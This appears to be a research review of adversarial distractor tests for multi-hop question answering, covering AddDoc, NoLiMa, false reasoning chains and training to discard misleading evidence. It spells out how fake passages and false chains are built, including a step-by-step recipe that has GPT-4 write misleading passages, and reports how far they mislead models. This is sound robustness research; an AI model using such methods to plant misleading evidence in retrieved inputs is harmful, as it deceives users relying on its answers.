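The resulting passage describes Valencia Street Circuit Limited, an Indian information technology company with its head office in Delhi. It shares almost all the wording of the gold passage but has no connection to Warrier. Jiang and Bansal checked 50 examples by hand and found none in which a fake passage contradicted the correct answer.

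They tested four readers, with four fakes for each gold passage that contained the answer. Bhuiya and colleagues later described AddDoc as an attack on BERT-based models, but these were older designs, recurrent networks trained on HotpotQA with GloVe vectors as input. Two of them processed the question in a single step. The other two had a component that attended to different parts of the question at each of two hops, and their training included finding the bridge entity. One reader of each kind also learned to mark the supporting sentences. The scores are exact match:

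| Reader | Usual training, original passages | Usual training, AddDoc | Training with fakes, original passages | Training with fakes, AddDoc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 42.32 | 26.67 | 41.55 | 37.65 |
| One-step, marks sentences | 43.12 | 34.00 | 45.12 | 44.65 |
| Two-hop | 47.68 | 34.71 | 45.71 | 40.72 |
| Two-hop, marks sentences | 46.41 | 32.30 | 47.08 | 46.87 |

The plain one-step reader's score fell by more than a third. On the questions it had answered correctly before and now got wrong, 96.3% of its answers included text from a fake passage, which strongly suggests it had been matching words. Not every failure was a simple swap of Mumbai for Delhi, because the reader chose the first and last words of its answer separately, and some answers began in one passage and ended several passages later.

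The two-hop design was not much protection. It started from a higher score but lost 13 points, and 14 when it also marked sentences.

Training on examples with fakes recovered about 11 of the one-step reader's 15.65 lost points and closed the gap almost completely for the readers that marked sentences. These readers may have learned to recognise passages made by AddDoc rather than to follow the chain. The fakes can contain implausible facts, such as a motor-racing circuit that provides consulting services, and step 4 doesn't remove that clue. When Jiang and Bansal doubled the number of fakes from four to eight, the scores of all four retrained readers fell again, by 1.2 to 3.5 points.

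### The same test on large language models

Bhuiya and colleagues repeated the test with three open models from 2023. They used the first 2,000 AddDoc examples and gave the models a few worked examples in the prompt, with no training on HotpotQA. The scores are F1:

| Model | Original passages | AddDoc |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 50.3 | 51.7 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 58.0 | 58.0 |
| Llama-2-70B | 53.9 | 54.6 |

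None of the scores fell. With 2,000 questions, the sampling error on each score is about one point, so the small gains mean little. A drop like the one in 2019 would still have been obvious, so these models weren't simply picking the sentence that shared the most words with the question.

Bhuiya and colleagues point out that a drop in performance on such a test is evidence of a problem, but the absence of a drop isn't evidence that a model completed both hops. The model may have learned in training that Tata Consultancy Services is based in Mumbai, or it may ignore the fake passage because nothing else in the input refers to a Valencia Street Circuit company. Some HotpotQA questions also need only one passage, so no fake can expose a skipped hop. Jiang and Bansal give the example of a question about who produced Jennifer Kent's first film as a director, where a single sentence names the film,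 the director and the producers.

Details of the measurement could also hide a modest effect:

- Under F1, the fake answer "World's Best Defender" still scores 0.67. Jiang and Bansal preferred exact match for this reason, although they saw the same trends with F1.
- AddDoc leaves comparison questions unchanged. If the 2,000 examples are typical of HotpotQA, about a fifth contained no fakes.
- The fakes take the place of real distractors. If a model found the real ones harder, it would gain on some questions what it lost on others.

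A count of the answers that changed from right to wrong would help with the last of these, but the published comparison gives only averages.

The same three models did score lower when the false passages were better written. Bhuiya and colleagues had GPT-4 write passages that answered slightly altered versions of the last sub-question, with no link between the passages. They consider this setting their closest to AddDoc. F1 dropped from 48.3 to 40.6 for Llama-2-13B, from 69.5 to 53.9 for Mixtral and from 69.8 to 59.7 for Llama-2-70B. GPT-3.5's F1 dropped from 80.5 to 64.3.

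The questions and prompts differed from those in the AddDoc test, so the sizes of the drops aren't comparable, but the models' resistance to AddDoc's clumsy fakes doesn't seem to extend to similar passages in general. The score of Longformer, a smaller model fine-tuned on HotpotQA, fell the most, from 84.7 to 61.0. Longformer was also the only model whose score dropped more with these isolated passages than with linked false ones, which fits the idea that fine-tuned models depend more on matching words.

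These passages resemble the gold ones in meaning as well as in wording, however, so the drops don't reveal which resemblance did the damage.

### Removing the matching words

*NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of shared words. It hid one sentence in a long text made of snippets from books and tested models with a question about that sentence. In one example, the sentence places a character called Yuki next door to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. The model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. In a harder version, the question is about Saxony, the state that contains Dresden, so the model needs two steps from memory.

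NoLiMa reproduces the difficulty of the last hop, where the sentence with the answer shares almost no words with the question. It is not a multi-hop test in the usual sense, because the text supplies only one of the facts. Only 6.9% of the words in NoLiMa's questions occur in the sentence that answers them, compared with 90.5% in the standard version of this test. The researchers also deleted sentences from the books if they resembled the question's keywords or suggested another answer. They assigned the characters' names at random so that models could not answer from memory.

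NoLiMa tested 13 models, most of them from 2024, with 7,540 trials at each text length. Nearly all did well on short texts. At 32,000 tokens, 11 of the 13 scored no more than half of what they had on short texts. GPT-4o, one of the two exceptions, still fell from 99.3% to 69.7%.

Length alone can't explain this, because the same texts were easy when the words matched. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B at 32,000 tokens:

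| Question | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Names the opera house itself | 98.5 |
| One step from memory (Dresden) | 56.2 |
| The same, with four names to choose from | 93.1 |
| Two steps from memory (Saxony) | 25.9 |
| The same, with four names to choose from | 87.2 |

Offering four names doesn't make the geography any easier. It lets the model guess, but a guess would be right only a quarter of the time. The names presumably help more by letting the model look for "Yuki" in the text. Modarressi and colleagues attribute the effect to attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to earlier ones. Attention is very good at picking up repeated words, but it has more trouble with looser associations as the number of competing tokens grows.

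The researchers then added a lexical distractor, an irrelevant sentence containing the question's keyword, such as "Dresden". GPT-4o's short-text score fell from 99.3% to 93.8%, and Llama 3.3 70B's from 97.3% to 84.4%. Without the distractor, GPT-4o had kept at least 85% of its short-text score up to 8,000 tokens, but with it, only up to 1,000. The shared word is probably the cause, since one more sentence hardly changes the length of the text, though a control sentence on the same subject without the keyword would have tested this more directly.

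This need not contradict the AddDoc result, because the two tests use word overlap differently. An AddDoc fake is a copy of the gold passage, so both match the question about equally well, and a model has no reason to prefer the fake on wording alone. In NoLiMa, only the distractor matches the question's wording. Many bridge questions are more like NoLiMa in this respect, as the counts of six and three for the Maineiacs question illustrate. The inputs also differ in length. Ten HotpotQA passages total roughly a thousand words, and most of the models tested in NoLiMa still did fairly well at that length.

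Reasoning before answering helps only partly. When Llama 3.3 70B wrote out its reasoning, its accuracy on two-step questions at 32,000 tokens rose from 25.9% to 34.3%. Modarressi and colleagues suggest that the gain is limited because the question contains a single clue and can't be split into simpler questions. On the ten hardest question-sentence pairs, the accuracy of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 fell from 99.9% on short texts to 31.1% at 32,000 tokens. The same team later tested four reasoning models from 2025 on those pairs. At 32,000 tokens, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored about 58.5%, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini scored 15.7% and 11.7%. The two best scores are a big improvement on o1's in a short time, so the strongest models of late 2026 may do considerably better. None of these reasoning tests included the added distractor.

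Small models still have the problem. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (November 2026) reports that Qwen3-4B scores 30.6% on NoLiMa at 4,000 tokens and 4.0% at 32,000. Qwen2.5-7B falls from 36.7% to 17.2%. On another question-answering task in the same comparison, both models stay above 75% at 32,000 tokens. The paper's method, which uses the question to adjust how a model encodes token positions, raises Qwen2.5-7B's NoLiMa score to 56.5% at 4,000 tokens but only 29.1% at 32,000.

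Accuracy on NoLiMa doesn't show which sentence a model relied on. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) adapts the test so that a model must also cite its evidence, in texts of up to a million characters. The citations help show whether a model that answered wrongly overlooked the right sentence or found it and drew the wrong conclusion.

A retriever and the model that reads its results can compound each other's errors, because the retriever selects the passages that most resemble the question. *UNREAL* (2026) measured this on NoLiMa by keeping the gold text in the input and varying the text around it. Distractors chosen by a retriever lowered the score more than the same number of random ones, and the difference grew with the number of distractors. Retrieved passages can resemble a question in meaning as well as in wording, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of shared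 words the way the added "Dresden" sentence does.

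## False chains that lead to a wrong answer

One HotpotQA question asks who created the 2003 remake of a vehicular combat game that Bally Midway released in 1983. The game is *Spy Hunter*, the remake is *Highway Pursuit*, and its creator is Adam Dawes. GPT-4 answered correctly until Bhuiya and colleagues added two invented passages to the input. One described *Road Blaster* as a 1983 vehicular combat game by Atari, and the other credited its 2003 remake to Jonathan Fields, the name GPT-4 then gave as its answer.

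The two passages form a distractor chain whose only error is the developer. Each passage is plausible, the second continues from the first, and together they lead to the kind of answer the question asks for.

A lexical distractor is easier to rule out than a false bridge entity. The fake passages in Jiang and Bansal's AddDoc test share the question's words, but nothing else in the input leads to them, so a model can discard them. A false bridge entity like *Road Blaster* has a passage that seems to fit the question. To reject it, a model has to check the passage against every condition in the question, including the developer's name.

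### A false path in one sentence

An earlier attack, described in *Reasoning Chain Based Adversarial Attack for Multi-hop Question Answering* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2021), put the whole false path into a single sentence. It kept the names in a HotpotQA question but changed the words that relate them in one hop, using antonyms where possible and otherwise words with similar vectors. It then added a fake answer and turned the result into a statement. For a question about an island 808 nautical miles northwest of Hawaii's capital, the correct answer is Laysan. The false sentence puts an "island of Guangzhou" southwest of the capital, and one question-answering model changed its answer to "Guangzhou".

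All three fine-tuned readers in the test did much worse. DFGN, built to follow links between entities step by step, fell the most, from 55.9% to 25.6% exact match. SAE, a stronger reader, fell from 67.7% to 43.0%, and HotpotQA's 2018 baseline fell from 42.5% to 29.9%. Retraining on altered examples made the readers more robust without hurting their ordinary scores much.

These drops don't show that the readers followed a false chain. The false sentence repeats most of the question, so a reader that only matches words would choose it too. Ding and colleagues also inserted it into every passage, including the gold ones, which made it hard to miss.

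### Building a chain from a changed detail

Bhuiya and colleagues spread the false path over two passages. For the question about how many people the Lewiston Maineiacs' arena can seat, their method works as follows:

1. Take the two sub-questions from an earlier study, in which people had checked them. They ask in which arena the team played its home games and how many people that arena can seat.
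2. Use grammatical rules to find what each sub-question asks for, such as "arena", and leave that word alone. The false answer will then be of the right type.
3. Choose a modifier elsewhere in the sub-question, such as "home" in "home games". Changing the noun itself would often produce nonsense.
4. Replace the modifier. RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, suggests ordinary words, and the researchers keep those that differ enough from the original but still fit the sentence. "Home" becomes "playoff". If the modifier is a name, GPT-4 invents another name of the same type.
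5. Hide the real arena's name in the second sub-question and give both sub-questions to GPT-4. It invents an answer to the first, "Maple Leaf Arena", and writes a passage about it. It then puts that name into the second sub-question and writes another passage, which gives the arena 4,500 seats.
6. Substitute the new passages for ordinary distractors, so that the model still receives ten passages, two of them gold.

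The changed detail doesn't always rule out the false chain as clearly as "Atari" does. Playoff games can be home games too, so a careful reader might wonder whether the Maple Leaf Arena also fits the question. The gold passage still gives the better answer because it explicitly states where the team played its home games.

The researchers made 547 examples by changing names and 132 by changing ordinary words. They inspected 100 of the name-change examples and found no contradictions with the gold passages. They inspected all 132 of the others and discarded 13. The fake passages averaged 81 words and the originals 96, so extra length can't explain lower scores.

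Five people also answered 49 of the altered questions. They saw only the relevant sentences from the gold and fake passages, and chose from four or five options. On average they got 70.6% right, and at least one of the five was right on 95.9% of the questions. Bhuiya and colleagues conclude that people have no difficulty with the fakes, which seems too generous, since the participants had an easier task than the models and still missed almost three questions in ten. Some of their answers were marked wrong because they had reported a contradiction. No group answered the same questions without the fakes, so we can't tell how much the fakes misled people.

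### How the models of 2023 did

The table gives F1 scores, followed by the points each model lost under different conditions. Longformer is the smaller model that Bhuiya and colleagues fine-tuned on HotpotQA.

| Model | Original | With fakes | Loss, two fakes | Loss, four fakes | Loss, linked fakes | Loss, unlinked fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 45.8 | 33.8 | 11.1 | 14.7 | 15.2 | 7.0 |
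| Mixtral-8x7B | 68.1 | 48.4 | 17.7 | 25.3 | 21.1 | 17.0 |
| Llama-2-70B | 67.7 | 53.2 | 12.1 | 21.4 | 15.6 | 12.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 77.2 | 52.7 | 20.6 | 35.4 | 23.8 | 25.2 |
| Longformer | 82.1 | 62.2 | 14.8 | 34.4 | 17.6 | 23.3 |

Of the four large language models, GPT-3.5 had the highest original F1 and the largest drop, from 78.5 to 43.1 with four fakes. Across the five models, adding the second pair of fakes lowered scores by about another 10 points on average.

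GPT-4 was more resistant. On 250 examples, its F1 fell from 87.1 to 79.9 with two linked fake passages and from 91.1 to 77.0 with four. GPT-4 had written the fake passages, so a model can evidently be misled by false chains it wrote itself.

The last two columns show whether it matters that the fake passages form a chain. In the unlinked version, half of the fakes answer an altered first sub-question and half answer an altered second one, but the two halves come from different pairs. One passage might place the Maineiacs' playoff games in one arena while another gives the capacity of a different arena. Linked fakes reduced the performance of the two Llama models and Mixtral more than unlinked fakes did, but reduced GPT-3.5's slightly less.

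For all the large models except Llama-2-13B, most of the drop in score remained when the false path was broken. The two columns also cover different questions. Llama-2-70B, for example, scored 65.3 on the original versions of the linked questions and 71.6 on those of the unlinked questions, so a gap of three or four points could come from the difference in questions. The experiment is strong evidence that well-written near-miss passages mislead these models, but weaker evidence that a complete false chain misleads them more than unlinked passages do.

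Better prompts helped little. Bhuiya and colleagues tried self-consistency, in which a model reasons several times and returns its most common answer. Llama-2-13B's loss shrank from 19.4 to 16.2 points and Llama-2-70B's from 15.5 to 13.6. An instruction to ignore irrelevant information reduced the smaller model's loss by two points but increased the larger one's by four. The instruction may not help much when the false passages look relevant.

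### CRiT-QA and a false chain for every hop

In the HotpotQA tests, a model that had memorized the real answer could use it to reject a false chain. Yun and colleagues avoid this in CRiT-QA by building even the correct chain from invented facts.

A question with *N* hops gets *N* distractor chains, each of which leaves the correct chain at a different hop. A language model invents the false facts and matches their types, so that a person replaces a person and a place replaces a place. It also changes the relations so that the false facts don't answer the sub-questions. Applied to the question about the county of Mark Dismore's birthplace, the method might produce these chains (the place names are made up for illustration):

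| Chain | First hop | Second hop |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Dismore was born in Corley Mills | Corley Mills is in Haskett County |
| Leaves at the first hop | Dismore went to school in Dunbar Falls | Dunbar Falls borders Pruett County |
| Leaves at the second hop | Dismore was born in Corley Mills | Corley Mills once belonged to Ostrander County |

A model that answers "Pruett" got the birthplace wrong, while one that answers "Ostrander" found the birthplace but then misread the relation. Counting each false answer separately could therefore show which step models get wrong, but Yun and colleagues report only overall scores.

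Their ablation, which adds one difficulty at a time, gives these exact-match scores:

| Input | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real passages | 59.08 | 34.96 |
| Rewritten passages | 50.86 | 24.77 |
| Rewritten passages plus distractor chains | 47.74 | 19.30 |

For both models, the false chains cost fewer points than the invented facts did: 3.12 for Gemini and 5.47 for Qwen.

However, Gemini's 47.74% is doubtful. The main results table gives Gemini 44.27% on the full dataset, which should be the same test, while Qwen's two figures agree. Gemini's scores by question length are 44.89% for two hops, 45.13% for three and 40.74% for four. No weighted average of those can reach 47.74%, so they fit the lower figure. If 44.27% is right, the chains lower Gemini's score by 6.6 points, which is twice the drop in the ablation but still less than the drop from the rewriting.

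Some of that loss may come from the length of the input, because the rewritten condition contains only the passages that the correct chain needs, and adding false chains makes it much longer. A control with the same number of harmless passages would separate the effect of length from the effect of the false chains.

Questions with more hops also get more distractor text. A false chain that leaves the correct one at hop *j* needs a new passage for that hop and every later one, so a question with *N* hops can have up to *N*(*N* + 1)/2 distractor passages, or 3 for two hops, 6 for three and 10 for four. GPT-4o's exact match falls from 43.84% on two-hop questions to 36.71% on three-hop and 31.85% on four-hop ones. Yun and colleagues attribute declines like this to both longer reasoning and more distractors, but their results can't show how much each contributes. Scores for each number of hops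 without the distractors would help separate the two effects.

A language model wrote all the passages, which could bias the results in either direction. It rewrote the gold passages from Wikipedia text but composed the distractors from scratch as short paragraphs about single facts. If models can recognise that difference in style, a risk Yun and colleagues acknowledge, the results understate how misleading a false chain can be. The results would overstate the problem if some false chains accidentally gave a valid second answer. Yun and colleagues don't describe a human check for this, and Bhuiya and colleagues had to discard about a tenth of the examples in the one group they inspected in full.

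### False chains and the models of 2026

Newer models do far better on the original fake chains. In *REALHOP*, Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested three recent models on 300 of Bhuiya and colleagues' examples, each with two linked fakes. DeepSeek V4 Flash answered 86.7% correctly, and Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max both answered 88.3% correctly. The same models scored between 80.7% and 82.3% on 300 ordinary HotpotQA questions.

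The two samples contain different questions, so the higher scores don't show that false chains help. They do suggest that this attack is now much less effective. Part of the reason may be that the models have memorized answers from HotpotQA, which has been public since 2018. When Tao and colleagues removed one gold passage and left the false chain in place, the models still answered 44.8% of the questions correctly on average.

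Other false chains still seem to mislead models. The three models averaged 63.8% on FalseCoTQA, a 2025 benchmark that adds false chains to MuSiQue questions, and 87.4% on a separate sample of ordinary MuSiQue questions.

Tao and colleagues then built their own, harder chains for 790 MuSiQue questions. Like Yun and colleagues, they replaced the facts with invented ones. They also inserted new sentences into the original passages, so a model can't spot the false chain by looking for whole passages in a different style.

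In one example, the correct path runs from Evan Hale to his son, who wrote a manuscript called *Winter Letters*, and then to the Harbor Museum, where the manuscript is on display. On the false path, Hale's nephew wrote *Cedar Pages*, which is on display at the West Museum. Both paths are complete, and a model can tell which is correct only from whether the question is about the son or the nephew.

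Some of the false chains are "strict". They depart from the question at one chosen hop and keep to its relations everywhere else. For example, Hale's son might have translated a second manuscript rather than written it. The "flexible" chains may depart at a later hop instead, and the checking process sometimes leaves only fragments of them. An ablation on 73 questions gave these average accuracies:

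| Input | Six earlier models (%) | Three recent models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original MuSiQue | 65.5 | 94.9 |
| Invented facts, no false chains | 58.8 | 93.0 |
| Plus flexible chains | 34.2 | 89.8 |
| Plus strict chains | 25.3 | 87.9 |
| Plus both | 19.5 | 82.8 |

The false chains lowered the recent models' scores by about 10 points and the earlier models' scores by 39. GPT-4o fell from 68.5% to 16.4%, and DeepSeek R1, an early reasoning model, from 72.6% to 37.0%. Gemini 3.6 Flash fell only from 94.5% to 89.0%, a difference of four questions. The prompt allowed only the answer in the reply, which probably hurt models like GPT-4o that don't reason before they reply.

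In these results, false chains did more damage than invented facts, the reverse of what happened in CRiT-QA. GPT-4o scored 8 points lower on CRiT-QA than on ordinary MuSiQue, even with invented facts and false chains combined, but its score fell 55 points in Tao and colleagues' ablation. The scoring and the questions differ, but hardly enough to explain the gap. More likely, the damage from a false chain depends heavily on how closely it follows the question. CRiT-QA deliberately gives its false facts relations with a different meaning, whereas Tao and colleagues look for similar relations that narrowly fail to meet the requirement. The few points that Gemini-2.5-Pro lost on CRiT-QA are therefore a poor guide to how much damage false chains can do in general.

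Tao and colleagues also looked at the wrong answers, because a lower score doesn't prove that a model followed the false chain. The recent models answered between 68.5% and 83.5% of the full set of 790 questions correctly, and between 64.3% and 69.5% of their errors exactly matched the end of a planned false chain. The true share may be higher, since exact matching misses rewordings. But a model that ignored the first hops and picked any entity of the right type would also give these answers fairly often, because each question has several false chains. The matches show that the inserted text misled the models, but they are weaker evidence that the models followed a false chain from the beginning.

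Tao and colleagues checked their questions more thoroughly than the earlier studies did. Two annotators examined 100 of them, and a third settled disagreements. They accepted 98 and rejected two, each of which had a pronoun that referred to the wrong entity. The annotators judged whether the evidence supported the given answer and whether the false relations did not support it. They didn't have to find the answer themselves, so there is no human score to compare with the models' scores.

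False chains may be harder to reject in long documents, where the deciding detail can be far from the rest of the chain. The researchers hid correct and false chains in texts of about 11,000 to 575,000 tokens and tested 16 models on 216 questions. Claude Opus 5 averaged 82.6% over three runs, GPT-5.6 Sol 64.5% and Gemini 3.6 Flash 41.2%. Kimi K2.6 scored lowest, at 26.1%. In a multiple-choice version, all three wrong options were the ends of false chains. Claude Opus 5 scored 94.4% on this version, while Qwen 3.7 Max scored 35.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

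Length must account for some of these errors, but nobody can say how many without a version of the texts that omits the false chains. Even so, the spread among models released within months of each other is striking, given that the three recent models were within 15 points of one another on the short questions.

A search system can reinforce a false chain by retrieving more passages that follow it. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) calls this "distractor latch" and reports that accuracy on chemistry questions is about 54 percentage points lower when it happens.

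### Training models to drop a false lead

If models fall for false chains because their training data contains few of them, adding more might help. *MAVEN* (Gao and Marttinen, 2026) did this with 6,000 questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, along with 3,000 from another collection. For the multi-hop questions, a large language model wrote "partial-chain distractors", which share entities, relations or answer types with the correct chain but lead to a wrong conclusion. The researchers discarded any that contained the right answer or made the question ambiguous.

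They also changed what the training rewards. Before answering, the model builds a list of evidence. It can add a passage, explain how two passages fit together, or drop one that turns out to be misleading. A second, fixed model judges the list *E* by how well it predicts the correct answer:

*V*(*E*) = (*ℓ*(∅) − *ℓ*(*E*)) / *ℓ*(∅)

Here *ℓ*(*E*) is the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens given the question and the listed evidence, and *ℓ*(∅) is the same average with no evidence listed. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to avoid division by zero.) If *ℓ* is 2.0 with no evidence and 0.5 with the two gold passages, *V* is 0.75. Adding a false passage that raises *ℓ* to 1.0 lowers *V* to 0.5. Dropping that passage restores *V* to 0.75 and earns a reward of 0.25.

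A passage for an early hop may be useless until the model finds the passage for the next hop. The method therefore gives extra credit at the end for every passage on the final list whose removal would lower *V*.

The table compares accuracy on LongBench v2, a general test of reasoning over long texts. Every trained version used the same data, including the partial-chain distractors:

| Model | Before training | Reward for the answer only | Best other reward | MAVEN |
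|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.9 | 32.0 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 38.0 | 38.8 | 40.3 | 43.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 43.7 | 43.5 | 44.8 | 48.8 |

The full method raised all three models' scores by 5 to 7 points. Training on the same examples with a reward only for the final answer added at most 2.1 points and slightly lowered the largest model's score. Exposure to false chains thus seems to help little unless the training also rewards a model for handling its evidence well. Gao and Marttinen didn't train a version without distractors, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the distractors. LongBench v2 also isn't a test of false chains.

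A more direct test used 150 held-out questions with distractors. Qwen2.5-14B trained with MAVEN had more than 85% of the gold passages on its final list and kept fewer distractors than versions trained with simpler rewards. Trained without the reward for dropping passages, it kept more distractors than any other variant compared. However, the test distractors were made the same way as the training ones, so the model may have partly learned to recognise their style. The same may be true of AddDoc's retrained readers. Testing the trained models on Bhuiya and colleagues' chains or on CRiT-QA would show whether the skill carries over to other distractors.

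Other training data includes single facts that nearly match the ones a question needs. *LongZero* (2026) uses a language model to invent small fictional worlds with question chains of three to five hops. Each chain comes with two or three false leads that share a bridge entity with it but differ in role, time or another attribute, such as a company's chief executive where the question needs its founder. The worlds must also include two people with the same surname and two organisations with confusingly similar names.

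## Failing to find evidence and failing to combine it

One MuSiQue question asks who wrote "Turn Me On" by the performer of "Happy Pills". The first gold passage identifies the performer as Norah Jones, and the second credits John D. Loudermilk as the songwriter. A model given both passages may overlook one, which is a failure to find evidence, or it may use both without linking them correctly, which is a failure to combine it.

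Error counts often don't distinguish failing to find evidence from failing to combine it. *Learning to Retrieve Missing Evidence for Long-Term Memory QA* (2026) attributes 63.5% of the errors on one benchmark and 87.1% on another to reasoning. But it counts every wrong answer as a reasoning error if the search had retrieved the evidence, even though the model may have overlooked that evidence in some cases.

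Distractors can make a language model fail to find the evidence or fail to combine it. The position of the evidence can also make the model fail to find it, even if nothing in the input is misleading, because language models often use text in the middle of a long input less than text at either end, an effect known as "lost in the middle". To separate these causes, experimenters move the gold passages without changing them, tell the model where they are, or remove the distractors.

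### Telling a model where to look

*Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (Zhang, Meng and Collier, 2026) does all three. Each input has 18 documents, including two gold ones, split into beginning, middle and tail "buckets" of six. Five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered 1,246 two-hop MuSiQue questions and 402 questions from NeoQA, a multiple-choice dataset about fictional news events. One of the five, Qwen3-8B, was tested with and without a "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering.

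In some runs, the prompt also told the model which two documents contained the answer. A correct pointer should help if the model fails because it overlooks a passage, but make little difference if it fails because it can't combine the facts. The table shows how many percentage points correct pointers added on MuSiQue when both gold documents were in the same bucket. The last column is the exact-match score with only the gold documents in the input.

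| Model | Gain, beginning | Gain, middle | Gain, tail | Gold documents only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.22 | 11.46 | 11.49 | 40.45 |
| Ministral-8B | 1.73 | 7.83 | 7.91 | 37.40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.26 | 12.12 | 11.04 | 19.58 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5.07 | 9.49 | 7.58 | 41.57 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.99 | 8.56 | 8.31 | 42.46 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 2.57 | 5.26 | 4.83 | 44.70 |

Every model gained, by up to 11.49 points in the tail, and the gains were smallest at the beginning, where models already did best. Zhang and colleagues conclude that finding evidence is the main bottleneck. That convincingly explains why position matters, but it is less convincing as an explanation of errors in general. The models still got more than half of the questions wrong when they were given only the gold documents and had nothing to search through. Exact match is strict, and the researchers estimate that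 softer scoring would add 8 to 15 points, but about 40% of the best model's answers would still be wrong.

The pointers do more than help a model find passages. They cut the candidates from 18 to 2, which may also make combining easier, so Zhang and colleagues treat the gain as an upper bound on the effect of better finding. Naming the documents that contain the answer presumably also discourages a model from declaring the question unanswerable, which the prompt allows. On four-hop questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 23.0% with 18 documents and correct pointers but 17.8% with only the gold documents, a difference that better finding can't explain.

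Misleading pointers, which name two irrelevant documents, did a lot of damage on MuSiQue. In a follow-up on 600 questions with Qwen2.5-32B, they halved the score from 38.2% to 19.0% when both gold documents were in the beginning bucket. With one gold document in the beginning and one in the middle, the same model scored as follows:

| Pointers | Exact match (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 30.5 |
| Both correct | 46.7 |
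| One correct, one wrong | 35.8 |
| Both wrong | 14.0 |

On NeoQA, misleading pointers did little harm and sometimes helped slightly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a MuSiQue chain breaks if the model misses the first document, whereas a NeoQA question may need two dates that a model can find separately. However, one of the two NeoQA questions they print is a chain, in which a model must identify a speaker before looking up what she said. They acknowledge that NeoQA's answer options may also explain the result by leading a model back to the right text.

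### Counting failures to combine

A more direct way to detect a failure to combine is to ask the sub-questions separately. Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026), in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, did this with two-hop HotpotQA questions in five languages. They gave Gemma-3-27B only the two gold documents. Among the full questions it got wrong, it answered both sub-questions correctly in 3% to 18% of cases when the question and documents were in the same language, and in 5% to 11% when the languages were mixed.

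In Bhuiya and colleagues' test, Llama-2-13B's share was much higher, at slightly more than half. But the model had ten passages to read, and the second sub-question names the bridge entity, which makes the right passage easier to find. Some of those errors may therefore have been failures to find evidence, which an input of only two documents largely rules out.

Meng and colleagues then gave the model the sub-questions one at a time, followed by the full question with its own earlier answers. On the cases where it had failed to combine the evidence, average F1 rose from 7.2 to 39.8. This score is still surprisingly low, since the answer to the second sub-question is also the answer to the full question. Some of these apparent failures may reflect differences in wording or translation that F1 penalises.

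### Is a chain as weak as its weakest link?

On MuSiQue, Ministral-8B scored 29.7% when both documents containing the needed evidence were at the beginning of the context and 18.7% when both were in the middle. With one in each position, it scored 21.5%, below the 24.2% average of those two scores. Zhang and colleagues call this the "Weakest Link Effect", in which accuracy falls to the level of the least visible evidence.

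Some of this drop would occur even if a model found each document independently. Suppose it finds a document at the beginning with probability *b* and one in the middle with probability *m*, and combines two documents it has found with probability *c*. Its score is then *cb*² with both at the beginning, *cm*² with both in the middle and *cbm* with one in each. The last is the geometric mean of the other two, which predicts 23.6% for Ministral. If the score depended strictly on the weakest link, the document in the worse position, it would be 18.7%. Ministral's actual score is between the two predictions.

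The averages also hide how much the very first position matters. In the same-bucket tests, one gold document always comes first in its bucket, so "both in the beginning" means that one of them opens the whole input. The split-bucket scores average over several places within each bucket. For 2WikiMultiHopQA's compositional questions, Zhang and colleagues report those places separately. These are exact-match scores without pointers, with positions counted from 1 to 18:

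| Positions of the gold documents | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 35.2 | 41.1 | 28.2 | 43.2 | 41.1 |
| 1 and 6 | 33.8 | 38.1 | 27.0 | 40.6 | 38.5 |
| 1 and 7 | 33.7 | 37.1 | 25.9 | 40.4 | 37.7 |
| 1 and 13 | 32.5 | 35.6 | 25.7 | 40.0 | 36.3 |
| 6 and 12 | 24.6 | 28.1 | 16.0 | 34.6 | 30.6 |
| 7 and 8 | 24.9 | 29.9 | 17.0 | 35.8 | 31.6 |

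Moving the second document from position 6 to position 7, which is in a different bucket, lowers the score by about a point at most. When one gold document comes first in the input, moving the other as far as position 13 lowers the score by only 3 to 5 points. The large drop comes when neither is first, even if one is still in the beginning bucket. On this dataset, one very well-placed document largely makes up for a badly placed one, which is nearly the opposite of a weakest-link effect. The datasets may differ, since Zhang and colleagues report that MuSiQue scores stay flat across positions within a bucket.

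MuSiQue's three-hop questions support the weakest-link claim better, because one gold document moves while two stay at the start. Ministral-8B scored 20.9% with all three in the beginning bucket and 9.6% with one moved to the tail, the same as with all three in the tail. Qwen2.5-14B scored 32.4% with all three at the beginning, 23.5% with one in the tail and 22.9% with all three there. These tests don't show whether every hop's document matters equally. If the document that moved usually contained the answer, its position might matter more than the others'. Moving each hop's document in turn would show whether it does.

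### What thinking changes

Zhang and colleagues report that "thinking" models score as well on noisy inputs as they do when given only the gold evidence. This result comes from one small model, Qwen3-8B, and mainly from NeoQA. On MuSiQue, distractors still lowered the same model's accuracy, and it improved when given correct pointers, which suggests that it still overlooked some evidence. Thinking also used about six times as many output tokens as answering without it.

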